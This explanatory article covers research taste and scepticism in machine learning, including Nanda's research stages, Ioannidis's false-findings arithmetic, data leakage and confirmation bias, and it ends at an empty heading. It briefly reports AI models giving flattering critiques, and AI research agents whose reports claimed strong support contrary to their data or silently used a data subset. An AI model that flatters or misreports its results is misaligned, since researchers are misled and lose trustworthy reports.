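# Research taste and scepticism in empirical machine learning: how researchers test their own hypotheses and judge evidence

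## What are research taste and scepticism in machine learning?

Research taste is skill in choosing problems, designing experiments and interpreting their results. Scepticism is withholding belief from a result, especially one's own, until serious attempts to explain it away have failed. Machine learning is the branch of computer science in which programs acquire their behaviour from data. Its researchers rely heavily on both taste and scepticism because their experiments often take few resources to run, and almost any experiment produces a number that someone can interpret as a success.

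Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, internally represents which words are nouns. She records the numbers the model computes while it processes a few thousand sentences. She then trains a small classifier to sort nouns from other words using only those numbers, and tests it on sentences it wasn't trained on. The classifier is right 85% of the time. The model may work out parts of speech and use them to choose its next word, or it may work them out without using them. Or the classifier may be detecting something that merely correlates with being a noun. The researcher can repeat the test, devise another, write up the result or drop the question, and the 85% figure alone is not enough to decide which she should do.

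### Neural networks and their insides

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, called weights. The input, such as a sentence or a picture, is first converted into a list of numbers. Each layer of the network multiplies that list by a table of weights, adds up the products and applies a simple function to the sums, such as one that replaces every negative number with zero. In symbols, a layer turns a list x into f(Wx + b), where W and b hold the weights and f is the simple function. Each layer's outputs, called activations, become the next layer's input. The weights stay fixed after training, but the activations change with the input, so the researcher in the example had to record them for each sentence.

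Training sets the weights, which nobody writes by hand. It starts from random values, compares the network's output on an example with the right answer, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. It repeats this over a very large number of examples. For a language model, the examples are ordinary text, cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Neel Nanda, who leads an AI safety team at Google DeepMind, told the podcast AXRP that a model receives "nappies" as two tokens. In this phase, the model's only task is to predict the next token from the ones before it.

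A model's initial weights and the order of its training examples are random. A seed is the number that determines these random choices, so training again with a different seed shows how much the result depends on them. Researchers compare finished systems using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers.

Much of machine learning goes no further than that score. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability study a trained network's internal workings to try to work out which algorithms it has learned. On AXRP, Nanda compared this to recovering a program's source code, which programmers can read, from the compiled version that a computer runs. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, describes the goal as a causal explanation of the computation inside the network, rather than a story that only sounds right.

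Nanda is most confident in a very small success. He reverse-engineered a one-layer network that had learned modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face, on which 9 plus 5 makes 2. In a 2023 interview, The Inside View's *Neel Nanda on mechanistic interpretability*, he explained that the network treats each number as a rotation around a circle. Making one rotation after another adds their angles, and a full turn returns to the start, so sums wrap around as they do on a clock. To Nanda's surprise, the network used trigonometry. It represented the inputs as sines and cosines and multiplied them together, much as in the school identity cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b.

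Few results are that clean, and the field has become less ambitious. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) splits reverse engineering into three steps: divide the network into parts, describe what each part does, and check the description. It also describes another approach, which starts with a concept people already have and looks for it in the network, as the researcher did with nouns. In 2025 Nanda, speaking to the interviewer Robert Wiblin, defined the whole field more loosely, as using a model's internals to understand it. That December, in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, he described how his team had moved from ambitious reverse engineering to work it can test on proxy tasks, which are measurable stand-ins for the safety problems it cares about. The change matters for the quality of evidence as well as for usefulness, because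 a measurable outcome can show that an idea is wrong.

### The main tools

The small classifier in the example is a probe, a model that predicts a property of the input from the network's activations. A linear probe, the simplest kind, multiplies each activation by a learned number, adds up the products and classifies the word as a noun if the total passes a threshold. Geometrically, training it means searching for one direction in the space of activations that separates nouns from other words.

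Unlike a probe, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) does not require the researcher to choose a concept in advance. It is a second network, trained to rewrite each set of activations as a combination of a few items from a large learned dictionary. The researcher then inspects the items to see what each one responds to. Researchers use SAEs because a single neuron, which is one number within a layer, often responds to several unrelated things. This happens because networks can pack more features into their activations than they have neurons.

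Ablation and activation patching change the network's computation instead of reading it. Ablation removes or overwrites part of the network to see how the output changes. Researchers commonly set the part's activation to zero or to its average value, which *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) compares. They can also substitute the activation the same part produced on another input. Activation patching copies activations from a run on one input into a run on another. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) explains that this takes three passes through the network. A researcher might run the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" and save its activations, run it on the same sentence about the Colosseum, and then run the Colosseum sentence again with one saved activation pasted in. If the answer moves from Rome towards Paris, that activation carried information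 about the landmark.

A circuit is a subset of a network's components that, according to the researchers who propose it, carries out a particular behaviour. The standard example is a circuit that continues repeated text. If a text has mentioned "Neel Nanda" and "Neel" appears again, "Nanda" is likely to follow. Language models predict this using attention heads, components that move information from earlier positions in a text to later ones. One head records at each token which token came before it. A later head finds the token whose record is "Neel", which is "Nanda", and raises the probability of that word. Nanda and his colleagues at Anthropic first found this pair of heads in two-layer models and then, he told The Inside View, in models with up to 13 billion weights.

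### Competing definitions of taste

Chris Olah, whom Nanda credits with leading interpretability when hardly anyone worked on it, defines "taste" narrowly in *Research Taste Exercises* (2021), as roughly the ability to choose good problems to work on. By that standard, the researcher with the probe showed her taste before she trained anything, when she decided that nouns were worth asking about.

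Nanda thinks this is the most discussed part of taste, but only one part. In *How I Think About My Research Process* (2025), he also includes sensing which anomalies deserve a closer look, designing experiments that distinguish between rival hypotheses, and choosing the most interesting story that the evidence can support. He thinks all of these draw on "an intuitive understanding of what good research looks like", informed by deep knowledge of the field. Researchers use taste in this sense whenever they face an ambiguous decision that no rule settles, so what a researcher does after seeing the 85% result depends on her taste as much as her choice of question did.

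In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) define taste as the ability to pick interesting problems, design experiments and interpret the results. They distinguish it from implementation, which is writing code, debugging it and running the experiments. Their definition is close to Nanda's but leaves out storytelling. To measure taste in AI systems, they had to narrow it further. Their test gives every participant a fixed problem, so it doesn't measure the ability to pick problems, which is all that Olah means by taste. Nanda's definition, in which taste enters into every decision, may describe research more faithfully, but taste in that sense is much harder to score.

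Other papers define research taste differently. *IdeaTaste* (2026) includes judging what to read, as well as which problems to pursue and which methods to try. Trehan and Chopra (2026), in *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice*, study only the choice of a next direction, given a goal and the results so far. In autumn 2026, Jaffe and Sherburn found that the best AI model outperformed their human experts, while *IdeaTaste* found that AI agents fell well short of human research communities. These findings can both be true because they concern different skills.

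The definitions also differ in the kind of support they have. Jaffe and Sherburn of P-Zero Research, who had earlier helped build a benchmark of machine learning engineering, report measurements, while Olah and Nanda draw on experience. Olah calls his text a rough note and says he is "hardly an expert" on building taste. Nanda has more cases to draw on. He had supervised over twenty papers when he wrote his account, and Wiblin says he has mentored fifty junior researchers. But most of his experience comes from one young field and from projects he helped steer, and he warns that his advice may not work for other people. Neither he nor Olah compares researchers who follow the advice with those who do not. Their rules are best read as the working habits of two respected practitioners, who give reasons that readers can judge.

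### Four stages and a rising demand for evidence

Nanda divides a research project into four stages: ideation, exploration, understanding and distillation. Each stage has a goal, which he calls a north star, for judging the next step.

The goal of ideation is to choose a fruitful problem. Researchers have little evidence to weigh at this stage, and a beginner can rely on someone else's judgement by taking a mentor's suggestion or extending a published paper.

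The aim of exploration is to gain information. Nanda's example of a starting point is the question of what changes in a language model when its developers train it further to hold conversations. The question is too vague to be true or false, which he considers normal. The researcher plots data in many ways, varies the inputs, follows up on anything odd, and often asks whether she is still learning anything. In *My Research Process*, the companion piece to his account of the stages, Nanda accepts fairly loose standards for this stage. The researcher can study a single prompt closely, and believing something false for a while does little harm as long as she moves fast and keeps trying to disprove her beliefs. He worries about researchers becoming attached to one or two ideas too early, and advises them to put most of their probability on "something I haven't thought of yet". He also thinks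 junior researchers often get stuck because they believe they are testing hypotheses when they are still exploring, and then feel bad for having no hypothesis to test.

The understanding stage begins once the researcher can write down a hypothesis and has some idea of what would count for or against it. The vague question about conversation might have become whether the model stores a summary of the user's message at the marker that closes the user's turn. The researcher now tries to gather enough evidence to convince themselves either way, and Nanda wants numbers where anecdotes were enough before. If only case studies are possible, he wants the researcher to choose them at random, because it is easy to pick flattering ones without noticing. He makes an exception for claims that something exists, which one good example can establish. He also asks whether each observation was more likely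 under one hypothesis or its rival, which is a stricter test than whether the favoured hypothesis predicted it.

In distillation, the researcher compresses the findings into a few claims and makes the case for them to other people. Nanda calls this "a higher bar than convincing yourself" because the reader he has in mind is more sceptical than the author and has seen none of the scattered evidence that persuaded the author along the way. The case therefore needs basic checks, sound statistics, comparison with strong simpler methods and a frank account of its limits. Writing often exposes a missing experiment, and Nanda considers it normal to return to an earlier stage.

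How much the 85% result is worth as evidence depends on the stage of research. During exploration, it is a good reason to spend another afternoon on nouns. During understanding, it is one observation, and the researcher has to ask how often she would have seen it if the model did not use parts of speech. Before making it the headline of a paper, she would need to have answered that question and to present her answer so that a stranger could check it. Nanda does not derive this rising standard from a theory, but it is easy to defend, because a wrong hunch in the first week wastes some of the researcher's own experiments, while a wrong paper leads other people to waste theirs.

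### Proposing and believing

Researchers use taste to choose what to test and scepticism to decide what to believe once they have results. The two can conflict. In *My Research Process*, Nanda warns against too much doubt during exploration, because researchers who refuse to pursue a promising but unproven idea never reach the consequences that would make good tests of it. To invent experiments, he temporarily assumes that the hypothesis is true, works out what else would have to be true, and looks for a consequence he could check.

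For the noun probe, one such consequence is that removing the noun information from the activations should damage the model's grammar. Finding that test takes taste. If the grammar is still intact after the removal, a sceptical researcher has to give up the claim that the model relied on the noun information, or show that the removal failed.

Akhbari (2026), in *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems*, makes a similar division for AI systems that carry out research, though he calls both halves taste. Generative taste is the rate at which a system proposes novel lines of work before it has seen any score. Evaluative taste concerns the gap between the score a system works towards and the quality that score should track. The complaint that such systems lack taste can mean that they propose too few new ideas or that they reward the wrong ones, and fixing one problem does not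 fix the other. The probe example has the same kind of gap, because the researcher wanted to learn what the model does with nouns, but the 85% accuracy measures how well a classifier can find them.

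## Why do wrong results so often look convincing?

Nanda tells newcomers to mechanistic interpretability to presume that every result is false until they have shown otherwise, and to be most suspicious of the exciting ones. He presents this as a lesson from experience. It also follows from a calculation that medical researchers have argued over since 2005, though some statisticians dispute the assumptions behind it.

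### How many positive findings are true

Suppose researchers test 1,000 hypotheses about language models, and 100 of them are true. Statisticians call that 10% the prior, the probability that a hypothesis is true before anyone tests it. The experiments detect a real effect 80% of the time, a rate called their power. When there is no effect, they still give a false positive 5% of the time. This rate matches the usual convention of calling a result significant if chance alone would produce one at least as strong no more than 5% of the time.

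The group will confirm 80 of its 100 true hypotheses and get positive results for 45 of the 900 false ones. So 45 of its 125 positive findings, or 36%, are wrong, even though every experiment ran properly and nobody exaggerated.

Ioannidis (2005), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, gave the general formula, with medicine in mind:

PPV = (1 − β)R / (R − βR + α)

The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of positive findings that are true. R is the ratio of true to false hypotheses among those tested, here 100 to 900. α is the false-positive rate, and β is the chance of missing a real effect, so 1 − β is the power.

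If the group instead analyses each experiment in seven independent ways, each with a 5% chance of a false positive, and reports whichever way works, it will get a positive result for about 30% of false hypotheses (1 − 0.95⁷ ≈ 0.30). The 900 false hypotheses then yield about 270 positive results. If the group still confirms 80 true hypotheses, only 80 of its 350 findings are true, about 23%. The extra analyses would also detect some of the 20 true hypotheses it had missed, but even detecting all 20 would raise the share to only 27%.

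The prior matters as much as the analysis. The same formula, with power held at 80%, gives these shares of true findings:

| Prior | False-positive rate 5% | False-positive rate 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 94% | 73% |
| 10% | 64% | 23% |
| 1% | 14% | 3% |

A result often excites people because they did not expect it, meaning they gave it a low prior. An experiment strong enough to settle a routine question would still leave a startling claim more likely false than true. This argument is weaker for results that are exciting because they would be useful. But Ioannidis also warns that very large and highly significant effects may, in most fields, be more likely to come from bias than from a discovery.

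Searching through many candidates lowers the prior further. In Ioannidis's example, a team tests 100,000 gene variants for a link to schizophrenia, and about ten are linked. With 60% power, a result that just passes the 5% threshold raises the chance that a variant is linked from 1 in 10,000 to about 12 in 10,000. A researcher who scans thousands of neurons or SAE dictionary items for one that seems to represent deception is in a similar position, unless she has another reason to expect that particular item to do so.

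### What the formula assumes

The formula assumes that each hypothesis is either true or false and that every true one has the same chance of detection. It takes into account only whether a result passed the threshold. It also requires a prior, which nobody has measured for interpretability, so the 10% above is an illustration.

Ioannidis added a term u for bias, the proportion of analyses that should have come out negative but that researchers report as positive anyway. Much of the dispute is about this term. Goodman and Greenland (2007), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False: Problems in the Analysis*, agreed that false claims are more common than many people suppose but denied that Ioannidis had proved they are the majority. They objected that his model treats a result with a p-value of 0.001 as no stronger evidence than one that barely reaches 0.05. (The p-value is the probability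 that chance alone would produce a result at least as strong.) They also objected that, in the model, even a "minimal" bias of 10% drastically weakens the evidence from any study. They considered the argument partly circular, because the only kinds of study that came out more likely true than false were those to which Ioannidis had assigned a prior probability of at least 50%.

In his *Author's Reply to Goodman and Greenland* (2007), Ioannidis pointed out that the formula works with any threshold, and that the share of true findings in his examples ranged from 0.1% to 85%. He defended the bias term with a limiting case. Even if an experiment never missed a real effect and chance never produced a false one, the share of true findings would be only R/(R + u), so most findings would be true only if u were smaller than R. For the group with the 10% prior, R is one ninth. If that group reports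 as positive more than about 11% of the results that would otherwise be negative, more data cannot make most of its findings true.

Neves, Tan and Amaral (2022), in *Are most published research findings false in a continuous universe?*, dropped Ioannidis's assumption that hypotheses are simply true or false. They simulated literatures of 5,000 published results in which effects came in all sizes, and counted an effect as true if it was large enough to matter. The share of published results that were true hardly improved. For a well-run clinical trial with a 50% prior, Ioannidis's formula gives 85% and the most continuous version of their simulation gave 76%. For an exploratory study of disease in a population, the figures were 20% and 17%. His pessimistic conclusion therefore doesn't depend on treating hypotheses as true or false, though it does depend on the bias and low priors he assumed,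 which the simulations kept.

Goodman and Greenland's point about p-values is less reassuring in machine learning than in medicine, because test sets are often large, which makes a tiny p-value easy to get. If the researcher with the noun probe tested it on thousands of words, half of them nouns, luck could not explain an accuracy of 85%. A bug or a flawed test set could, and testing on more words would not remove either problem.

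Replication has the same weakness. *Most Published Research Findings Are False—But a Little Replication Goes a Long Way* (Moonesinghe, Khoury and Janssens, 2007) showed that repeating studies raises the share of findings that are true. In the earlier example, a second positive result from an independent experiment of the same quality raises the probability that the finding is true from 64% to 97%. This calculation holds only if errors in the two experiments are independent. If a colleague reruns the same code on the same data, any bug in the code affects both results, so her agreement adds much less evidence.

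### Bugs that help

Most programming errors in an experiment crash the program, make the result worse, or make it better. Researchers have to fix crashes, and they recheck the code after a disappointing result because a bug might explain it. They don't have the same reason to recheck after a good result, so errors that improve results are the most likely to reach the paper. This bias can occur even when the researcher is honest and careful, because it comes entirely from when she decides to look for bugs.

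Even a small bug can make a wrong result look convincing. Nanda warns that different language models expect different special markers around a user's message, and that using the wrong ones may degrade a model only slightly, enough to corrupt the results without anyone noticing. If the degraded model is the one a researcher's method is compared against, the method looks better than it is. Nanda also advises researchers who let an AI system write their code to rewrite the key experiments by hand before publishing them.

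Researchers can't easily measure how often helpful bugs survive, because errors that nobody looks for go uncounted. Data leakage is the best-documented problem of a similar kind.

### Data leakage

Leakage happens when a model gets information during training or evaluation that it would not have in the situation the claim is about. The simplest case is a test question that was also in the training data. The model can then answer from memory, so its score exaggerates how well it would do on new questions. *On the Evaluation Protocol of Gesture Recognition for UAV-based Rescue Operation* (2026) lists the typical symptoms as unusually high accuracy, very smooth learning curves and few confusions between categories, all of which look like success to a hopeful researcher.

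In *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2023) distinguished eight types of leakage. Several come from failing to keep training and test data apart, for example by leaving duplicates in both. In another, the model receives an input it should not have, as when a study predicted high blood pressure using a record of whether the patient took drugs for it. In the remaining types, the test set does not match the claim, as when a researcher wants to diagnose new patients but tests on new images of patients already in the training data.

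The noun probe could fail in this last way. The researcher tested it on new sentences, but "dog" and "house" probably occur in the training sentences too. The probe may have learned a list of words that are usually nouns, which would be weak evidence that the model works out parts of speech. Splitting the data by word instead of by sentence would remove that shortcut.

Removing leakage can greatly change a result. Soltaniani (2026), in *From Data Leak to Secret Misses*, studied programs that search source code for passwords and keys left in by mistake. Programmers copy code, so the same passages turned up in training and test data. Removing exact duplicates lowered one standard model's score from 0.89 to 0.77, and removing near-duplicates as well lowered it to 0.65.

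Kapoor and Narayanan reviewed research on predicting civil wars, where political scientists had reported that complex machine learning models far outperformed logistic regression, a decades-old statistical method. Every paper they reviewed that claimed this advantage had leakage. Some had filled in missing values using the training and test data together, and one had used proxies for the outcome as inputs. Once the errors were corrected, the complex models had no meaningful advantage. The papers had appeared in leading journals, and no reader could have found the errors from the text alone.

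The same survey gathered reviews that had found leakage in 294 papers across 17 fields. Kapoor and Narayanan call this a lower bound, and it is not a random sample, since they looked for reviews that had found errors. Their running list, Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, had grown to 648 papers from 30 fields by May 2024. The proportion of faulty papers varied widely between the reviews on the list, from 18 of 122 in one review of brain imaging to all 17 in one of satellite imaging. Kapoor and Narayanan add that a claim affected by leakage may still be true, but the evidence for it falls short or supports something narrower. They also think that careful researchers make these errors, and Narayanan has made several himself and expects to make more.

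Language models make leakage harder to rule out, because their developers often don't disclose the training data and much of the public internet may be in it. Evertz, Risse and colleagues (2025) measured the effect in *Chasing Shadows* by deliberately adding test examples to a model's additional training. Leaking 20% of the test set raised the model's F1 score by about 0.08 to 0.11, on a scale from 0 to 1 that accounts for both missed cases and false alarms. The gain grew almost in proportion to the amount leaked. Researchers could easily mistake a gain of that size for an improvement from a new method.

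### Choosing after seeing the results

A hand-picked example misleads because the reader cannot see what the author left out. Suppose an SAE has 10,000 dictionary items, and one in 500 seems, by coincidence, to respond to a neat concept on the few texts a researcher reads. She will find 20 such items, and a figure showing the best four will look persuasive. Nanda's rule of choosing case studies at random guards against this.

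Whole datasets can have the same fault. Kapoor and Narayanan cite a study of autism diagnosis that left out borderline cases, which are often the hardest to diagnose. The accuracy was real for the remaining cases, but it did not apply to the people a clinic would see.

Researchers have even more freedom in their analysis. The one with the noun probe must choose which layer to read, whether names count as nouns and how to score the answers. With twelve layers, two definitions and two scores, she has 48 possible analyses. They overlap heavily, so they give her fewer than 48 independent chances of a false positive, but seven independent chances were enough to raise the rate to 30%. She may run only a handful, stop when one looks right and feel that she made each choice for a good reason. Researchers use the same freedom when they train a network with several seeds and report the best run.

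In 2005, Ioannidis wrote that findings are less reliable where analytical methods are still experimental and researchers report only the best results, and he gave artificial intelligence as an example. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (2026) compared four classes of leakage across 2,047 datasets and found that selection leakage, which arises when test results influence what a researcher chooses to report, did the most harm.

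Researchers can still look at data and change their minds, which is most of what exploration involves. The mistake is to count the observation that suggested a hypothesis as a test of it. If layer 7 gave the best accuracy on one set of words, the researcher can fix layer 7, the definition and the score, then test them once on words she has not used. If the 85% came from her freedom to choose, accuracy should be lower on the new words.

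### Rerunning interpretability research

Many of these errors can't be seen in a finished paper, so Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), in *The Story is Not the Science*, built an AI system, MechEvalAgent, that also checks the code and data. It reads a project's plan, report and code, reruns the experiments and completes a list of pass-or-fail checks. These cover coherence (whether the conclusions match the results), reproducibility (whether the code works and gives the same results again) and generalisability (whether the finding extends to a new model or new data).

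The team applied it to 30 pieces of interpretability research, in three groups of ten. In one group, an AI research agent had repeated published studies, including Nanda's work on modular addition. In another, the agent had investigated open questions, such as how a model represents sarcasm. The last group was code that human researchers had released with their papers. Over 90% of the 30 had at least one reproducibility failure, and 80% had at least one coherence failure.

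Some of the failures were serious. One AI-written project looked for the circuit that completes sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". A good circuit should preserve most of the full model's preference for the right name. This one's preference was −4.2% of the full model's, so it leaned slightly towards the wrong name, yet the report concluded that the evidence "strongly supports" the hypothesis. In another project, removing the proposed circuit had only 0.73 times the effect of removing randomly chosen parts of the model.

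Another agent calculated its main measure on only the first 20 examples and didn't say so. This made its result look weaker, since the full dataset gave a correlation of 0.72 instead of the reported 0.66. Undisclosed choices don't always make a result look better, but a reader of the report could not have known whether this one had raised or lowered the correlation.

The headline percentages need careful interpretation. Twenty of the 30 projects came from an AI agent, so the percentages don't describe the published literature. A project also failed a category if it failed a single check in any of three runs. When Bai and colleagues required two of the three runs to agree on a failure, more projects passed. One coherence check requires error bars or a statistical test, and 80% of projects failed it, which is enough to account for the whole coherence figure. Missing error bars are a fault,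 but a much less serious one than a conclusion that contradicts the data. The reproducibility checks include one for redundant code, on which the system and the human judges usually disagreed. They also count code that failed to run at first, even if the agent repaired it a few steps later.

Human experts used the same checklists and found 87 problems. MechEvalAgent found 67 of those and 51 that the humans had missed, mostly by running code. The comparison is weaker than it sounds, because only one human judge examined each project, and all three judges were also authors of the study. The same three rated the quality of the system's findings. Still, a reader can check many of the extra problems directly. For example, one of the human-written projects contained a notebook that would not open because of a missing bracket. Two versions of the system that could not run code, one of which saw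 only the report, agreed with the human judges far less often and failed too many projects. Reading alone can therefore miss real problems and also report false ones.

### How much published work is wrong?

Nanda estimates that at least half of papers are close to useless because their authors were not sceptical enough. This is a personal estimate, and he does not describe a sample of papers or a rule for deciding which are useless. He often dismisses a paper because he can see a simple, boring explanation for its results that the authors never tested. He is also sure that at least one paper he co-authored in the past year or two is substantially false.

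*To Err Is Human* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest relevant measurement. It used the AI model GPT-5 to look for objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas and miscalculations, in 2,500 papers from two leading machine learning conferences and a journal. GPT-5 found an average of 4.7 mistakes per paper. Most were minor, but between 24% and 36% of papers, depending on the venue, had at least one that could affect the results or mislead a reader. One paper, for example, gave the size of a dataset as 30 million pairs when it was about 0.3 million. The researchers checked 316 of the reported mistakes by hand and confirmed 83%. They also planted 90 errors in their own papers, and GPT-5 caught 60% of them, so the true number of mistakes may be higher.

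These figures make it reasonable to expect errors in a typical paper, but they neither confirm nor refute Nanda's. A paper's main claim can hold despite a wrong formula, and a paper with no mistakes can still be useless in his sense if a duller explanation fits its results equally well. Bianchi and colleagues deliberately left experimental design out of their count. Evertz and colleagues came closer to assessing it. Two researchers read each of 72 papers on language models and security for nine known pitfalls, including leakage and reliance on irrelevant features of the data. Every paper had at least one pitfall, and the papers discussed only 15.7% of those present. Even this doesn't show how many conclusions would turn out to be wrong. To find out, someone would have to draw papers at random, write down the most boring explanation for each main result, and run the experiment that could distinguish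 it from the paper's own explanation.

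## How do researchers try to break an explanation they favour?

Researchers can look for boring explanations of a result before they publish it. This is hard because the person who has to think of an objection also hopes it is wrong. Nanda therefore treats attacking an idea as a separate way of working, and switches to it once the idea starts to look good.

### Three modes of research

Nanda told The Inside View that when he has a guess about what a network is doing, he tests its consequences, hoping to confirm it. When those experiments go well, he begins to worry about wishful thinking and turns to red-teaming, looking for the experiments and rival explanations most likely to show that his idea is wrong. He still believes the idea at this stage, telling the interviewer, "I think I'm right, but I'm insecure about it."

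The remaining mode, which he calls "gaining surface area", is undirected exploration for when he is confused and has no hypothesis. He thinks most of his biggest insights came from it.

The interviewer also pointed out that Nanda had elsewhere told researchers to be willing to be surprised, which seems to conflict with starting from a hypothesis. Nanda thinks they need both, because someone with no expectations has trouble noticing that a result is odd. In his view, a researcher who can think of four explanations in five minutes is much better off than one who can't think of any, but she should still assume they are probably all wrong.

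### The steps of an attack

Nanda's advice includes most of the steps in a careful attempt to break an explanation. Writing predictions down in advance is also standard practice in clinical trials. The researcher whose probe picked out nouns with 85% accuracy might proceed as follows.

1. State the claim precisely. "The model represents nouns" is too vague to fail. "The model's activations at layer 7 show whether a word is a noun in this particular sentence" could turn out to be false.
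2. List dull rival explanations. The probe may have learned which words are usually nouns. It may be reacting to the previous word, since nouns often follow "the". The code may have a bug.
3. Find a prediction on which the explanations disagree. "Watch" is a noun in "He mended her watch" and a verb in "He let her watch". A probe that relies only on the word itself, or on the word before it, can't tell the two apart.
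4. Write down what would count against the claim. She might decide that accuracy below 60% on 200 such pairs, where guessing gives 50%, would sink it.
5. Run the cheapest test that could do this. She already has the probe, so she only needs to write the sentences.
6. Show the claim and the evidence to someone who has no stake in it.

A realistic rival explanation for a probe's success is that it combines signals for separate tokens. Nanda told The Inside View that models are very good at storing the current token and the ones just before it. A probe for the phrase "social security" can therefore succeed by adding a signal for "security" at the current token to a signal for "social" at the previous one, even if nothing in the model treats the phrase as a unit.

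Writing down the threshold beforehand matters because almost any result looks acceptable after the test. If the probe scored 58% on the "watch" sentences, a hopeful researcher could call that partial support, or decide that the sentences were unusually hard. If she had written down a threshold of 60%, she could still argue this, but she and her colleagues would know that she had changed her mind.

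For the last step, Nanda recommends asking a mentor or another researcher. He also uses AI models because they are easy to ask, but their answers tend to be flattering. In his interview for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, he suggested telling the model that someone else wrote the text and wants brutal criticism, so that pleasing the user requires finding fault. He also gives one model's answer to another, preferably from a different company, and asks it to look for flaws. It may invent some, which he considers the right problem to have. Researchers can check the flaws it lists and dismiss the invented ones, but they can't check a flaw that nobody mentioned.

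### How much a result should change a belief

A short calculation explains why the explanations have to disagree about the test. It uses odds, which are the probability of one explanation divided by the probability of another:

new odds = old odds × P(result if the favourite is true) / P(result if the rival is true)

Suppose the researcher thinks her favourite explanation and the word-list explanation are equally likely, and retests the probe on new sentences full of ordinary nouns. She gives high accuracy a probability of 0.9 if her explanation is right and 0.8 if the probe has learned a list of words. The likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.8 = 1.125, so high accuracy would raise her belief in her explanation only from 50% to 53%.

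The "watch" sentences are a harder test. Suppose a high score has probability 0.8 if she is right and 0.1 if the probe relies on a word list. The ratio is now 8, so a success raises her belief from 50% to 89%. She would need 18 independent successes on easy tests to raise it as much. She is more confident of passing the easy test, which makes it more comfortable to run, but she learns much less from it. She also learns more from failing the hard test, which would cut her belief to 18%, compared with 33% for failing the easy one.

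Nanda considers explicit numbers overkill most of the time. A researcher can usually tell without a calculator whether two explanations disagree about a result.

The calculation is also incomplete because it includes only two explanations. Textbook hypothesis testing assumes that researchers can list all the possibilities, but Nanda thinks that in exploration they usually can't. For example, he had not expected a network to do modular addition with trigonometry. He therefore advises keeping most of one's probability on "something I haven't thought of yet".

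Suppose the researcher gives 20% to her favourite, 20% to the word list and 60% to explanations that nobody has proposed. The hard test succeeds. Her idea is now eight times as likely as the word list, but how much she should believe it depends on how likely the result was under the unknown explanations:

| Probability of the result under unknown explanations | Belief in the favourite afterwards |
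|---|---|
| 0.1 | 67% |
| 0.5 | 33% |
| 0.8 | 24% |

Nobody can calculate the number in the left-hand column, because it depends on explanations nobody has thought of yet. But the researcher can try to keep it low by choosing predictions so specific that few other explanations would share them. She can also think of more explanations, since beating one rival only shows that her idea is better than that rival. Each new explanation moves some probability from the unknown group to ideas she can test.

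### Where the advice comes from

The American geologist Thomas Chamberlin warned in an 1890 essay, on what he called the method of multiple working hypotheses, that scientists grow attached to their own explanations, as parents do to a child, and start to notice the facts that suit them. He recommended developing several explanations at once, so that scientists don't become attached to just one.

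In "Strong Inference" (1964), the biophysicist John Platt described a routine for ruling out hypotheses. The scientist devises alternative hypotheses, designs an experiment whose possible outcomes would each rule out at least one of them, runs it carefully enough to get a clear result, and repeats the process with the hypotheses that remain. Platt believed that molecular biology had advanced so quickly because its researchers worked this way. He recommended asking what experiment could disprove a given hypothesis, and what hypothesis a given experiment could disprove.

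The philosopher Karl Popper gave a logical reason to look for disproof. Seeing many white swans can never prove that all swans are white, because the next one could be black, but seeing a single black swan disproves the claim.

Results about neural networks are seldom so clear-cut. A probe that is right 70% of the time doesn't prove or refute much, and likelihood ratios suit such evidence better than Popper's all-or-nothing rule. Platt's routine also works best when the true explanation is among those listed, but Nanda's advice is based on the assumption that it often isn't.

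### Wason's number puzzle

In *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task* (1960), the psychologist Peter Wason tested whether people try to disprove their own hypotheses without being told to. He told 29 psychology students that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a simple rule. To discover the rule, they wrote down other sets of three numbers, and he told them whether each set fitted. He asked them to announce the rule only when they felt highly confident.

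The rule was any three numbers in increasing order. Most students guessed a narrower rule, such as numbers that go up in twos, and tried sets like 8, 10, 12. These sets fit both rules, so the students kept hearing that they were right. Only a set that broke their guess, such as 1, 2, 9, could have revealed the mistake.

Six students gave the correct rule at their first announcement. Thirteen announced one wrong rule, nine announced two or more, and one never announced any. The six who were right first time tried eight sets on average before announcing a rule, compared with fewer than four for the 22 whose first announcement was wrong. Of those 22, 15 had tried no set that conflicted with their stated reasons. When Wason told students that a rule was wrong, the next set they tried still fitted that rule more than half the time.

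The experiment was small, and Wason also asked the students to use as few sets as possible, which may have contributed to the result. The more serious objection is to the rule he chose.

Klayman and Ha (1987) argued in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing* that the students were using a sensible strategy on a task set up to make it fail. The strategy, which they called positive testing, is to check cases where the hypothesis says the property should appear. Take the guess that the numbers go up in twos. If the true rule were "three even numbers", the set 1, 3, 5 would fit the guess but get the answer no, so a positive test would expose the error. If the true rule were "consecutive even numbers", only positive tests could expose the error. Positive tests didn't help Wason's students because every set that fitted their guess also fitted his broader rule.

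Interpretability researchers may need to test inputs that fit their explanation as well as inputs that don't. Suppose an item in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary responds to one text in 10,000, and a researcher thinks it detects French. If she checks random English texts, the item will almost always be inactive, whether she is right or wrong. French texts are a much better test, because she would be wrong if the item stayed inactive on them. But if the item actually responds to any foreign language, every French text will fit her guess, and she will only discover the mistake by testing another language, such as Spanish.

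Klayman and Ha also describe an experiment by Ryan Tweney and colleagues that kept Wason's rule but changed the feedback. People heard "DAX" if the numbers in a set increased and "MED" if they did not, instead of "yes" or "no". They tried even fewer sets that they expected to break the DAX rule, but they solved the puzzle much more often because they treated MED as a second rule and looked for examples of it. This supports Chamberlin's advice, since people may find it easier to look for evidence for a named rival than for evidence against their own explanation.

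### When a prediction fails

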